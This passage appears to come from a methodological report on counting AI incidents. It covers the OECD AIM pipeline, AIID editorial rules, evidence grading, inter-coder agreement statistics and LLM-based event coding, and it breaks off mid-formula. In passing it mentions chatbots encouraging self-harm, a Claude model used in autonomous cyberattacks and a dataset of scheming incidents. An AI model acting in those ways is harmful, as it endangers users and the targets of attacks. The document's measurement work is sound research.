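AIM also has a headline definition and a set of less visible rules. Its definitions separate incidents, in which harm occurred, from hazards, in which it plausibly could have. By mid-2026 AIM contained 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. More than a third of its entries were therefore hazards, so a chart of all entries mixes actual harm with potential harm.

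Event Registry, a news service that handles over 150,000 articles a day, first groups articles about the same happening into clusters. The OECD calls each cluster an event and takes only those with an AI-related tag, such as "facial recognition" or "self-driving car", which leaves about 1,000 events a day.

Two language models then filter the events. A small one, GPT-4o mini, reads Event Registry's summary of each event and discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. Using the small model first saves money, but any incident it discards never reaches the larger one.

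Next the models classify each article in the event from its own text, and AIM labels the event by a vote across those classifications. If an event started as an incident but two of its three articles are classified as hazards, AIM relabels it a hazard. If no article qualifies as either, AIM drops the event. The vote protects against a misleading summary. But reprints are counted separately, so two copies of an agency story could outweigh one article by a local reporter who had better information.

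AIM chooses three articles by the ranking of their outlets, and another model, o3-mini, uses them to write the title and summary and fill in fields such as country, type of harm and severity. Finally, AIM checks whether it already has the event. It converts the summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the ten existing entries with the most similar numbers, and uses o3-mini to check whether any of them belongs with the new event. If none does, AIM creates a new entry.

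AIM runs this process daily on events that are one to four days old. Coverage of most stories peaks within four days, but stories about harm often last much longer. A death may lead to a lawsuit months later, then to a settlement and a magazine feature. The similarity check could in principle attach these to the original entry, but like the magazine interview about Tarn Ferries, they could well get their own entries.

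A summary table on OECD's method page gives the number of entries this produces as around 10 incidents or hazards a day, but a note below the table gives an average of 30 a day. So AIM keeps either 1% or 3% of the events it analyses. Stanford HAI reported a record month of 435 entries, or 14 a day, which is closer to the lower figure. OECD's two figures may come from different periods, or one may include entries that AIM later merged.

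AIM also accepts composite reports, which describe a pattern or a total instead of a single event. OECD's *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026) counts as one incident, based on researchers' finding that Chinese hackers had more than doubled their volume of attacks. AIM correctly explains that the attacks had already happened and caused harm, but the entry would still add only one to the count if the hackers had increased their attacks tenfold.

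### AIID's editorial rules

At AIID, people decide what is an incident. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to ask five questions about each submission:

1. Is there a specific event?
2. Is an AI system identifiable?
3. Did the system help cause the harm?
4. Was there harm, or a credible near miss?
5. Is the evidence adequate?

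For the third question, editors consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The fourth covers near misses, which makes AIID's "incident" broader than OECD's in one respect. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, AIID counts it as a near miss, while OECD's definitions would make it a hazard. If the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, AIID's editors usually leave it out because a built-in safeguard worked. They file warnings, laboratory demonstrations and studies of general patterns separately, as "issues".

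In the guide, a report is a piece of evidence, and an incident is the editors' account of what happened. One incident can have many reports. A later lawsuit, fine or apology goes into the existing record, however much time has passed. An editor would therefore put all the coverage of Tarn Ferries, including the magazine interview and next year's anniversary article, under one incident. To do this, the editor has to find the old record, which gets harder as the archive grows. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that suggests matches between new reports and existing incidents.

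Editors also have to date each incident. They prefer the date of the event, then the date harm first occurred, and use the publication date only as a last resort. For example, Anthropic announced on 13 November 2025 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude model to attack roughly 30 targets. The company had detected the campaign in mid-September, but the AI Incident Database uses the date of the announcement, so a monthly chart would show the attacks about two months late.

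The same campaign shows why choosing a unit is hard. AIID has one entry for about 30 targets. OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025), the AIM entry, also treats it as one event. A dataset of victims could have had up to 30 entries. Atherton and McGregor allow editors to record both a campaign and a single attack within it if each record is useful to someone searching the archive. They tell editors to link the two records and not to create one for every target. This helps readers find cases, but anyone who counts the records will count some harm twice.

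Some harms don't divide naturally into separate events. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton et al., 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It isn't clear when the algorithm came into use or when the harm ended, since some children went into foster care. Editors could record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for every family. Similarly, a chatbot with millions of users may make the same mistake thousands of times. The AI Incident Database (AIID) treats repeats as "variants", which are separate incidents with the same system and similar causes and harms, but its editors can't document thousands of them. An AIID incident titled after a US investigation into more than a dozen fatal accidents involving Tesla's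 Autopilot also has the same weight in a count of incidents as one faulty court filing.

### Counting cases of self-harm

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* shows how much a trend can depend on whether one counts database entries or instances of harm. The researchers wanted to count the conversations with US users in which an AI system had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They had a language model search AIID for matching entries and estimate how many instances of harm each one described. It found two entries for 2024, with an estimated two instances, and 12 entries for 2025, with an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 instances.

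The researchers then read the entries. Both entries for 2024 were individual suicides. Of the 12 for 2025, six were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and three were safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful answers. The other three were composite reports: a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on the Character.AI platform, an OpenAI statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking, and an assessment of harmful chatbot characters on several platforms. The OpenAI statement and the assessment accounted for nearly all the increase.

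A similar search of AIM, limited to relevant types of US entries, found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed composite reports and duplicates, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID, matching entries | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
| AIID, estimated instances of harm | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | 5,000- to 55,000-fold |
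| AIID, individual cases | 2 | 6 | 3-fold |
| AIM, matching entries | 8 | 77 | almost 10-fold |
| AIM, individual cases | 1 | 3 | 3-fold |

The threefold growth in individual cases is the most defensible of these figures, but it is weak evidence of a trend because there are so few cases. AIM had eight matching entries per case in 2024 and about 26 in 2025, so most of the growth in its entries came from more coverage of each case and from composite reports.

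The huge estimates for AIID may not be too high as a measure of harm, since the paper's own estimate from usage data is in the millions of conversations for both years. But composite reports with large totals entered the database in 2025, and there were no comparable reports for 2024. The jump between the two years therefore depends on when organisations published figures about chatbots and is weak evidence of when chatbots caused harm.

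Under the October 2026 guide, AIID's editors would probably file the safety tests and most of the composite reports as issues, leaving the six individual cases. To keep composite reports, a monitor could give every entry a type, such as single event, campaign or composite, and record the number of people harmed as a range in a separate field. It could then chart only single events and keep the larger totals for other uses.

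### Recording certainty separately from severity

Entries also differ in how well sources support them. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a website that tracks cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI, grades the evidence of AI use in each attack. It calls an attack "confirmed" if the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that AI was used and has evidence such as system logs or recovered prompts. "Strong" means that a credible security firm or agency inferred the use of AI from traces such as the style of the code. "Suspected" means that AI use is plausible but the evidence is thin or second-hand. On 17 November 2026 the site listed 289 incidents, of which 146 were confirmed, 110 strong and 33 suspected.

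The grade doesn't depend on how much damage the attack did. An attempt to deceive LastPass, a password-manager company, by cloning its chief executive's voice is confirmed, while a Hong Kong romance fraud involving HK$360 million is only suspected. On a single scale of "seriousness", a coder would have to decide whether a well-documented failed attempt ranks above a large fraud with weaker evidence, and other coders would decide differently.

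A combined score also hides information that analysts need later. Suppose a coder reads an unverified claim that an AI-run attack has shut down a power grid. The coder rates the severity as 5 if the claim is true, thinks it is 40% likely to be true, and enters the product, 2. The entry looks the same as one for a confirmed nuisance attack with a severity of 2, even though the grid attack's score will change to 5 or 0 once the claim is confirmed or refuted. Combined scores would also rise if investigators found stronger evidence for old attacks, even if there were no new ones.

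AIM's vote between incidents and hazards can confuse severity with certainty in this way. Suppose five articles cover an AI system's failure at a hospital. Two report that it injured a patient, and three mention only a risk. AIM would label the event a hazard, the category for harm that has not occurred, even though the articles differ on whether it did.

Other datasets record uncertainty in different ways. UCDP has its "unknown" category for victims, and it releases likely events monthly in a preliminary dataset, though some of these events are left out of the annual one. AIID's editors write "allegedly" or "reportedly" in titles, which warns readers but is hard to use in a calculation. Paeth and colleagues describe a more useful method from one of the classification schemes that researchers have applied to AIID. The scheme labels each technical cause of a failure as "known" or "potential",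 and editors can upgrade a label when better evidence appears.

A separate grade lets an analyst check whether a trend depends on weak evidence. *AI Hacking Incidents* recorded 27 attacks in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to mid-November. The increase is just as visible among confirmed attacks, which made up 47% of the total in 2023 and 2024 (15 of 32) and 51% since then (131 of 257). If the site had simply begun to accept more rumours, the confirmed share should have fallen.

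The site records in a separate field how much of each attack the AI carried out. AI assisted a human in 197 of the 289 attacks, was semi-autonomous in 67 and ran 25 on its own. This distinction matters for anyone interested in loss of control, because a confirmed case may involve only a criminal who asked a chatbot to polish an email.

Evidence grades don't correct for changes in reporting. Many attacks are confirmed only because an AI company searched its logs and published what it found, so the number of confirmed attacks will rise if more companies do this. Independent checks are rare, with only 57 of the 289 incidents having two or more independent publishers.

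## Measuring agreement between coders

Two coders using the same codebook may judge the same report differently. To find out how often this happens, researchers have coders label the same reports without seeing each other's answers, then calculate an agreement statistic. If agreement is low, the published counts depend on who did the coding.

### Four statistics

Percent agreement is the share of reports that coders label identically. It is easy to understand, but coders who guess will also agree some of the time. Two people who answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins will agree on about half. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) write in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* that almost all specialists consider percent agreement flawed for this reason but disagree about how to estimate the part due to chance.

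Cohen's kappa is the usual correction when two coders sort every report into unordered categories, such as incident, hazard or neither:

κ = (*Pₒ* − *Pₑ*) / (1 − *Pₑ*).

*Pₒ* is the observed agreement. *Pₑ* is the agreement expected if each coder assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 if the coders always agree, 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts, and negative if they agree less often than that.

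Ordinary kappa is a poor fit for ordered scores because it ignores the size of a disagreement. If two coders rate severity from 1 to 5, scores of 4 and 5 lower kappa as much as scores of 1 and 5. Quadratic weighted kappa penalizes each disagreement by the square of the gap, so a one-point gap has a penalty of 1 and a four-point gap has a penalty of 16. The statistic is 1 − (average observed penalty / average penalty expected by chance). In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), raters scored AI models that process geographic data. They disagreed most about how easy the models were to obtain and run, but always by a single level, so the weighted kappa was still 0.912.

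Weighted kappa's small penalties for near misses aren't always appropriate. In *Scheming in the wild*, almost three quarters of the incidents had exactly the minimum score needed to count. A one-point disagreement about such an incident would barely affect weighted kappa but could decide whether the incident entered the dataset. A project with a cut-off should therefore also report how often its coders agree on whether a report meets it.

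Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − *Dₒ*/*Dₑ*,

where *Dₒ* is the observed disagreement and *Dₑ* the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of coders and with missing ratings, so it suits projects in which several people each read part of the material. Researchers can count all disagreements equally or, for ordered scores, give larger gaps more weight.

### Two cases with 96% agreement

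Suppose two coders read 100 reports and decide whether each one describes an AI incident. They agree on 96 and disagree on four, with each coder marking two of the four as incidents. The table compares the results when incidents are rare with the results when they make up half the reports. The two statistics just above the bottom row are alternatives to kappa.

| | Incidents rare | Incidents common |
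|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 2 | 48 |
| Both say no | 94 | 48 |
| Only the first coder says yes | 2 | 2 |
| Only the second coder says yes | 2 | 2 |
| Percent agreement | 96% | 96% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| PABAK | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Share of each coder's yes labels that the other coder also gave | 50% | 96% |

In the rare case, each coder says yes to 4 reports and no to 96. By chance, both would say yes with probability 0.04 × 0.04 and no with probability 0.96 × 0.96, for a total chance agreement of 0.9232. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.9232) / (1 − 0.9232), or 0.48. In the common case, each coder says yes to half the reports, so chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.92.

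Alpha is almost the same. In the rare case, the coders gave 200 labels, 8 yes and 192 no. Two labels drawn at random would differ 7.7% of the time. The coders differed 4% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 4/7.7, or 0.48.

The low scores reflect a real problem, because when the events are rare, coders can agree on 96% of reports and still produce an unreliable count. In the rare case, the coders flagged six reports between them, but both flagged only two of these. A monitor that counted only reports flagged by both coders would publish 2, and one that counted reports flagged by either would publish 6. In the common case, the two rules give 48 and 52. News monitors usually face the rare case (AIM discards nearly all the events it analyses).

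The score for rare events is also unstable. If the coders had both said yes to one of the four disputed reports, kappa would have risen from 0.48 to 0.65. For common events, the same change would have raised it only from 0.92 to 0.94. A monitor can get a steadier estimate by testing coders on more reports, or on a sample with extra likely incidents. However, a kappa from the enriched sample doesn't apply to the monitor's ordinary stream of news.

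### Objections to kappa

Kappa can be low even when coders nearly always agree, which critics call the kappa paradox. In *BanTMedQA* (2026), two raters checked question-and-answer pairs for a medical dataset in Bangla. Each endorsed 95% of the pairs and they agreed on 90.4%, but kappa was −0.011. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which tracks AI harms through social media comments, reports a kappa of exactly zero on some subsets in which one annotator gave every item the same label. The formula guarantees this result because, when one annotator's label never varies, the observed agreement equals the agreement expected by chance.

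Weighted kappa can also be low when coders mostly agree. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, two annotators gave the same score 78.6% of the time on one scale and never differed by more than a point, but their weighted kappa was −0.11.

Two alternatives are common. Prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) treats all categories as equally frequent. For a yes-or-no question it equals 2*Pₒ* − 1. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) points out that it therefore depends only on observed agreement. Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For a yes-or-no question, its estimate is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of yes labels. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that this estimate cannot exceed 0.5. In the rare case above it is only 0.077,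 which is why AC1 is so high.

*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) summarises the dispute over replacing kappa with AC1. Konstantinidis and colleagues recommend AC1 for small samples with skewed labels because it often varied less from sample to sample than kappa did in simulations. Vach and Gerke object that AC1 uses a different model of chance, so a researcher who switches to it is measuring something else rather than correcting kappa.

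Vach and Gerke's objection is important for incident monitors. In the table, AC1 is higher in the rare case than in the common one, although the coders shared only half their yes labels. *BanTMedQA* is a real example, with an AC1 of 0.894 and a PABAK of 0.808. Its percentages imply that both raters rejected the same pair only about 0.2% of the time, which is about what would happen if each had rejected 5% of the pairs at random. The raters agreed that most pairs were fine but not on which ones were bad, and of the three statistics, only kappa reflected this. The paper does not claim high agreement beyond chance.

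No single statistic is enough to measure agreement when labels are skewed. For this reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports alpha, kappa and percent agreement together. A monitor should also publish the four counts at the top of the table so readers can calculate any of these statistics.

### Agreement about which events to include

Coders can agree on labels and still disagree about which events belong in the dataset. Suppose two coders read the same 1,000 articles and each pick out 50 events, but only 20 events are on both lists. They give the same label to 19 of those 20. The project could truthfully report 95% agreement on labels, even though 60 of the 80 events they found are on only one list.

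Ruggeri, Gizelis and Dorussen (2011), in *Events Data as Bismarck's Sausages?*, tested the coding of their own data on governance events in UN peacekeeping, which their coders drew from the Secretary-General's reports. According to Demarest and Langer, independent coders both picked out only 18–41% of the relevant events. The project then had team leaders highlight the events and assistants code only those. This stops assistants from choosing different events, but an agreement score for their labels doesn't measure whether other leaders would have highlighted the same ones. Two projects on protest in Western Europe had more overlap between coders, about 60% in the first and 70% in its successor.

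Ruggeri and colleagues found that low reliability can cause systematic errors and biased conclusions, as well as the random noise that researchers often assume is its only effect. In a trend line, a change of staff could cause such an error. If a strict coder found 40 incidents in the 2025 articles, and a more lenient successor would have found 60 in the same articles, the change of coder alone could raise the 2026 count by half.

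To test selection, a project has to give a second coder a sample of the raw articles, including those that the first coder rejected. If the coders answer yes or no for each article, kappa works as above. If they have to find events within long documents, they have no list of non-events, which kappa requires, so the share of events that both found is a more natural measure. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *Data coding and inter-rater reliability (IRR)* describes such a test, in which the group gives several coders the same document and compares what they identified, classified and counted.

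Weidmann and Rød (2015) note in *Making uncertainty explicit* that reports of the same event often contradict each other. Coders who merge the reports themselves may also disagree about how to resolve the contradictions, which can lower reliability. Weidmann and Rød propose coding each report separately and combining the results by a stated rule, such as taking the lowest death toll. Researchers can then see whether coders disagree about what a report means or about which report to believe.

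### What projects publish

Demarest and Langer report that many conflict datasets on developing countries come with no agreement statistics. ACLED relies on successive reviews. According to ACLED (2023), researchers check their own work each week, a research manager checks it for consistency across the region, and a final reviewer compares regions. But *LEMONADE* (Semnani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper with co-authors from ACLED, describes the first round as a check by another researcher who knows the region.

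Semnani and colleagues report a separate check, in which ACLED's quality team compared 1,265 randomly selected events with the codebook. The team found 5 events with the wrong event type, 32 with missing entities (such as an armed group that took part), 12 with inaccurate locations and 30 with other problems. If no event had more than one problem, 79 events were affected, or 6.2%. Fewer than 1% of the individual labels were wrong.

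These error rates are low, but they don't measure agreement between independent coders. A reviewer who sees an existing code only decides whether it is acceptable, and in a borderline case two codes may both be acceptable. A second coder who started from the article might have chosen the other one. The check also covered only events in the dataset, so it could not find events that ACLED's researchers had overlooked.

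*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, the study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, is closer to a proper test. Two members of the team coded incidents independently, and the researchers calculated agreement on a random sample of 150 before the coders discussed their differences. Alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode, meaning how the system or its use went wrong. Kappa was 0.58 for a flag that marked a plausible worst case when reports could not confirm the harm. The paper gives no agreement score for choosing which incidents to include. The Loss of Control Observatory has also published agreement scores.

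When coding failure modes, the coders had particular trouble distinguishing breaches of regulation or governance rules from violations of contextual norms, such as using a system where children's safety calls for more supervision. These two categories contain 227 and 398 incidents, or 47% of the total. A chart of either category over time could therefore change noticeably with a different pair of coders, though a chart of the two combined would probably be steadier. Demarest and Langer describe this as a general trade-off, since coders apply broad categories more consistently but broad categories are less informative.

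### Where the thresholds come from

The study of child-related incidents treats its failure-mode findings as provisional because their alpha score is at the very bottom of the range that supports only tentative conclusions. That range, 0.67 to 0.80, comes from a convention set out by Klaus Krippendorff, the communication scholar alpha is named after. Under the same convention, values above 0.80 support firm conclusions.

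Many researchers interpret kappa using a scale by Landis and Koch, which calls 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged these divisions were arbitrary.

The choice of statistic also affects how strong the agreement appears. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of personality disorder diagnoses, one set of ratings had a kappa of 0.565, which is moderate on this scale, and an AC1 of 0.757, which is substantial. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against using the scale for AC1. In the rare case above, a researcher who ignored this advice could call the same labels moderately reliable or almost perfect, depending on the statistic.

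A better threshold would depend on how much error each use of the data can tolerate. In *Reliability in evaluator-based tests*, Beckler, Thumser and colleagues (2018) started with 300 time measurements that experts had made from video. They simulated 4,900 evaluators with different combinations of systematic and random error to see how much error a given agreement score implied. A project that tracks AI risk could likewise add simulated coding errors to its data to find how low agreement can fall before those errors could explain the trend.

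### When coders agree on the wrong answer

Coders can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Two coders who had only the first article about Tarn Ferries would both wrongly record a permanent loss. Demarest and Langer point out that agreement statistics also don't detect when all the coders misread a rule in the same way.

Agreement is better evidence of accuracy if coders make their mistakes independently. Dorussen, Lenz and Blavoukos (2005) argue this for experts in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Expert Interviews*, using Condorcet's jury theorem. The theorem shows that if voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, their majority is more likely to be right than any one of them.

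If two coders each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so an answer they share is correct about 94% of the time (64/68). A shared yes is much less trustworthy when events are rare. If only 4% of reports describe a real incident, a report that both coders mark yes is a real incident only 40% of the time, because there are so many other reports to mislabel. Coders who read the same article or took the same training are also likely to make some of the same mistakes, so their agreement is even weaker evidence.

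### Training and adjudication

Demarest and Langer recommend testing coders in a pilot and then regularly on 5–10% of the data, because teams that wait until the end may have to discard or recode much of their work. Researchers can use the results to clarify the codebook and keep the more reliable coders.

Both steps raise the agreement score, but not always by improving the data. Coders who work together may develop unwritten habits that a new team with the same codebook would not share. If a project keeps only the coders who agree with the majority, it may lose the one person who noticed a mistake the others were making.

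Adjudication means settling disagreements, either by discussion or by a senior coder's decision. After adjudication, agreement is 100% by definition, so researchers have to calculate the agreement statistic beforehand, as *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* and *Move Fast and Mend Things* did. That score reflects the individual coders' labels, and the adjudicated labels may well be more reliable. To measure how much more, a second team would have to repeat the whole process, including the discussions. Instead of adjudicating, some projects keep every rating and use a statistical model to estimate each rater's error.

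Good agreement in a pilot may not last in a series that runs for years, because coders leave and those who stay may change their standards. A project could check for this by mixing some 2024 reports, including rejected ones, into its coders' work in 2026. If the coders accept reports that the project rejected in 2024, part of any rise between those years comes from the change in coding.

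## Coding news by machine

Software can apply the same rules to every article, so it should avoid the gradual changes in standards that affect human coders. It can also keep up with the daily news, which no human team can read in full. But software makes its own errors, and when real incidents are rare, these errors can raise a monitor's count simply because there is more news about AI.

### Dictionary coders

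Event-coding programs reduce a sentence to a record of who did what to whom. One test sentence reports that the Algerian activist Salaheddine Sidhoum went on hunger strike to protest human rights violations by Algerian security forces. The correct record has Sidhoum as the source actor, the security forces as the target and "protest" as the action.

The Kansas Event Data System (KEDS), an early program from the 1990s, found these parts by matching words against dictionaries. According to Schrodt, it produced publishable data on the Middle East with dictionaries of about a thousand political actors and a couple of thousand verb phrases. Each phrase had an action code, so the program would code "staged a hunger strike" as a protest. Its successor, TABARI, worked in much the same way, while PETRARCH analysed the grammar of the whole sentence to work out who was acting on whom.

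Dictionary coders had trouble with complicated text. *MDAF* (Ma, Ding and colleagues, 2026) notes that TABARI missed many events when a long, dense passage described several at once. Small changes in wording can also change how an event should be coded. Under PLOVER, a more recent codebook, Sidhoum's hunger strike is a protest, but announcing one is a threat and ending one is a concession, although sentences reporting the three share most of their words.

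ICEWS and GDELT (the Global Database of Events, Language and Tone) used the same kind of record on a much larger scale. ICEWS had over 100,000 entries in its actor dictionary and drew on about 200 news sources. GDELT covers thousands of outlets and gives each type of event a score from −10 for the most conflictual to +10 for the most cooperative. It creates a separate row for each pair of actors and each event code, so one event can fill several rows. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) therefore counts distinct article URLs instead of rows.

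In 2015 Schrodt put the precision of ACCENT, a coding program from BBN, at about 80%. Schrodt thought the newest programs were probably approaching the accuracy of human teams, partly because long-running human projects were less reliable than claimed. Schrodt also compared ICEWS with a dataset coded from BBC monitoring reports alone and found that their weekly counts typically had a correlation of only about 0.45.

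Schrodt also showed that adding news sources can make automated data worse. Suppose a program codes each article correctly 80% of the time. With five articles about one incident, it has a 99.97% chance of producing at least one correct code, and it produces one wrong code on average. With 50 articles, the chance of a correct code can barely rise, but the program produces ten wrong codes on average. The One-A-Day filter keeps any wrong codes that differ from one another. A human coder who read all 50 articles would normally record one event.

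### Giving a language model the codebook

A language model can code events without a dictionary. Researchers give it the codebook and the text and ask for the actors and the action. Ma and colleagues have the model find each event with its source and target before classifying it, which makes the model less likely to attach an actor to the wrong event.

*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four small open models follow a codebook. The researchers marked the source and target in each text, so the models only had to choose the action from 15 categories. Performance was measured by macro-F1, the average of the categories' F1 scores, which gives rare and common categories equal weight. Mean macro-F1 was 0.457 when the models saw only the category names, 0.574 with short definitions, and 0.633 with added examples and rules for difficult cases.

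Universal PETRARCH, one of the later dictionary-based coders, scored 0.463 on the same test, about the same as the language models without definitions. The best score, 0.824, came from a 2024 system for which researchers turned the codebook into hand-written hypotheses and a decision tree. Careful work on the rules improved results more than switching from a dictionary to a small language model did.

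Even with the fullest codebook, the models didn't apply the rules consistently. Reversing the order of the codebook's entries, without changing any definitions, changed 21.2% of predictions on 312 examples. Accuracy hardly moved, from 0.619 to 0.625, because new errors roughly cancelled out new correct answers. A monitor that checked only accuracy would miss this instability, even if the number of events in individual categories changed. It could detect the problem by coding a sample with the entries in both orders and having a person read the articles whose labels change.

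Some errors depend on who the actor is and how the actor is described. Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, tested models on ACLED's descriptions of 1,000 events in Nigeria and 1,000 in Cameroon. Gemma 3 4B labelled 18.29% of battles as violence against civilians and never labelled violence against civilians as a battle. In Nigeria, Mistral 7B recognised violence against civilians 22.5 percentage points less often when state forces had committed it. Adding phrases that cast an actor as illegitimate changed up to 66.7% of labels in Cameroon and 34.2% in Nigeria.

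Muki and Owolabi also trained two models on 81,104 ACLED events from Africa. Both were at least 94% accurate, and the changes in wording barely affected them. They still labelled far fewer actions by state actors than by non-state actors in Nigeria as violence against civilians. But one model's error rates in Nigeria were similar for both groups, so much of the gap may reflect real differences in what the groups did.

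Both studies tested small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Frontier models are far more capable, so the small models' error rates are a poor guide to theirs.

### Frontier models and human coders

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) reports the broadest recent test. The test uses one yes-or-no classification task from each of 14 political science studies, with 100 texts per task. Thirteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, labelled the texts using the same codebooks as the three researchers, who worked independently.

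In the seven tasks on which the humans agreed most, their average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61. Agreement between models and humans was between 0.47 and 0.64 for all 12 models other than Mistral 7B, the oldest. In the other seven tasks, human agreement was 0.28, and the same 12 models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. The models also had trouble with the same texts as the humans. In the more reliable tasks, they matched a human coder on 89% of texts when the other two humans agreed with each other, but on only 66% when those two disagreed.

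By these measures, the labels of recent models can't be told apart from those of another careful person. This is a modest standard because the three coders had no training or practice round and did not discuss difficult cases. A trained team would probably have agreed more. A clearer codebook for one task raised human agreement from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several models improved to between 0.54 and 0.64, but two of the smallest got worse.

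*Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)* (2026) had similar results with GPT-5.2. On 250 items, the model's agreement with the final human labels was 0.599 for content type and 0.688 for narrative frame. The two human coders' agreement with each other was 0.612 and 0.665.

The most relevant test for AI monitors is in *Whose Risks Count?*, which used two Anthropic models to code AI incidents. Claude Opus 5.5 coded every incident and supported each label with a quotation, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 independently coded a 10% sample. On 100 incidents, Opus and a human coder agreed with a kappa of 0.92 across the labels. Between the two models, kappa was 0.88–0.90 for the type of risk, but only 0.66–0.84 for which organisation had deployed the system. These scores are high, but they don't measure how well the models find incidents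 in the news.

Good agreement on labels doesn't guarantee an accurate count. *Not in My Backyard* (2025), a study of attitudes to homelessness, warns that a model can have moderate F1 or kappa and still assign a category too often. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025), GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 counted events in 11 recorded work sessions. Their counts of moments of frustration correlated at 0.82 with a human coder's, but they over-counted most types of event. A monitor of AI risk with the same fault could rank months correctly and still publish totals that were too high.

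### Why a second model is not an independent coder

Two models from the same company may share training data and methods, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Agreement between Opus and Sonnet is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement between Opus and a person. The researchers resolved the models' disagreements by hand, but this could not catch errors the two models shared.

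*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared mistakes on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

For yes-or-no labels, what matters is how often two models make errors on the same reports. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that both accept the same false claim:

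*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the models' false-positive rates, meaning the share of false claims that each accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose both rates are 1%. Both models will wrongly flag the same irrelevant report in one case out of 10,000 if their errors are independent, and in about 37 if the correlation is 0.36.

Gorbett and colleagues found the correlation of 0.36 by testing open models from the same family and reading their judgements from their internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly under another method of reading the activations. Each model's accuracy mattered more than whether the two came from the same family.

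Adding more models has limited value for the same reason. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes as *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ), where *k* is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.391, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time.

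Nakamura and colleagues recommend that people review the texts on which models disagree, since humans often disagree on them too. A monitor also needs to check some articles on which all its models agree.

### False positives when incidents are rare

Even a low false-positive rate causes problems when nearly all articles are irrelevant. Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 reports, 10 of which describe separate AI incidents, using a model with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It would correctly flag about 9 incident reports and wrongly flag about 10 irrelevant ones. If the amount of irrelevant news doubled, it would wrongly flag about 20 reports while still finding only about 9 incidents.

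| | Original news | Twice the irrelevant news |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 1,000 | 1,990 |
| True incidents | 10 | 10 |
| True incidents flagged | 9 | 9 |
| Irrelevant reports flagged | 9.9 | 19.8 |
| Total flags | 18.9 | 28.8 |
| Precision | 48% | 31% |

About half the model's flags are wrong in the original news. When irrelevant news doubles, flags rise by 52% even though no new incident has occurred. The model's recall and false-positive rate are unchanged, but its precision has fallen. A monitor that measured precision once and assumed it stayed constant would publish a false increase in incidents.

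If the error rates are known, an analyst can correct the count. Let *N* be the number of reports, *T* the number of true incidents, *r* the recall, *f* the false-positive rate and *F* the number of flags. The model flags *rT* true incidents and *f*(*N* − *T*) irrelevant reports, so

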